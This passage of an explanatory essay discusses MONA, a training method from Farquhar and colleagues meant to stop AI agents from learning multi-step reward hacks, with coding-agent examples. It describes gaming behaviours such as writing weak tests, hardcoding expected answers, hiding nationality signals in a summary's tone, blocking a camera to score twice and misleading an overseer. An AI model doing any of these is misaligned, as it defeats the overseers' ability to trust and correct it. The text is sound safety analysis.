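Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they lead to the higher total. MONA compares only the first step, where the thorough tests get 0.95 and the easy ones 0.90, so it favours the thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because they do not enter the objective for its current action. The overseer doesn't even have to know that the trick exists. MONA therefore protects better than potential-based shaping, which would leave the trick worthwhile.

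MONA protects only against tricks that need more than one step. If the easy tests had earned 0.98 because they left less room for error, MONA would have favoured them too. The model could also still write a program that lists the expected answers, because that takes only a single step. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

The experiment also had only two steps, and the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. It shows that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work over the dozens of turns in a repository task.

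### Where the approval comes from

Most of the step judges in the earlier sections learned from results, so although they seem a natural source of approval, their approval would be shaped by outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval that depends on outcomes, using a task in which a model summarises a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decides from the summary alone. They set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the summary's tone, while MONA did not. But when approval was based on the result a fixed model got by finishing the task, the hidden signals appeared again.

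Restarting a coding agent from a prefix and counting successes can lead to approving a weak test, if that test makes the continuations more likely to succeed. A judge that predicts results without running anything could make the same mistake if it has learned that weak tests tend to precede success. In MONA, the overseer has to judge whether an action is a good way to do the task, and giving it a definition of good work would be safer than training it only to forecast scores.

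The main objection is that the agent can then be only as far-sighted as its overseer. Suppose an agent reorganises the scheduling library at the third request in a way that would make the ninth much easier. If the overseer sees only a large, unnecessary change, it gives a low score, and the agent never learns from the later success. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant, but that an overseer would probably not have approved.

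The limit is less strict than it first appears, because recognising a good plan is easier than inventing one. The agent can explain why it wants to reorganise the library, and a team can spend more time on approvals during training than while the agent is in use. But the agent could also persuade the overseer of something false, so it would help to check its claims against the code.

An engineer can also compromise by crediting each action with the rewards of the next few steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a simple grid game, where an agent could score twice by blocking a camera. Counting rewards from more steps made up for poor approval estimates, but counting too many led the agent to block the camera again. For a coding agent, the size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. If one step is a three-hour request, the agent can write weak tests and a program that passes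 them within that step, and MONA offers no protection. The overseer has to understand the purpose of every edit if each edit is its own step.

Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer follow, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could usually detect and correct.
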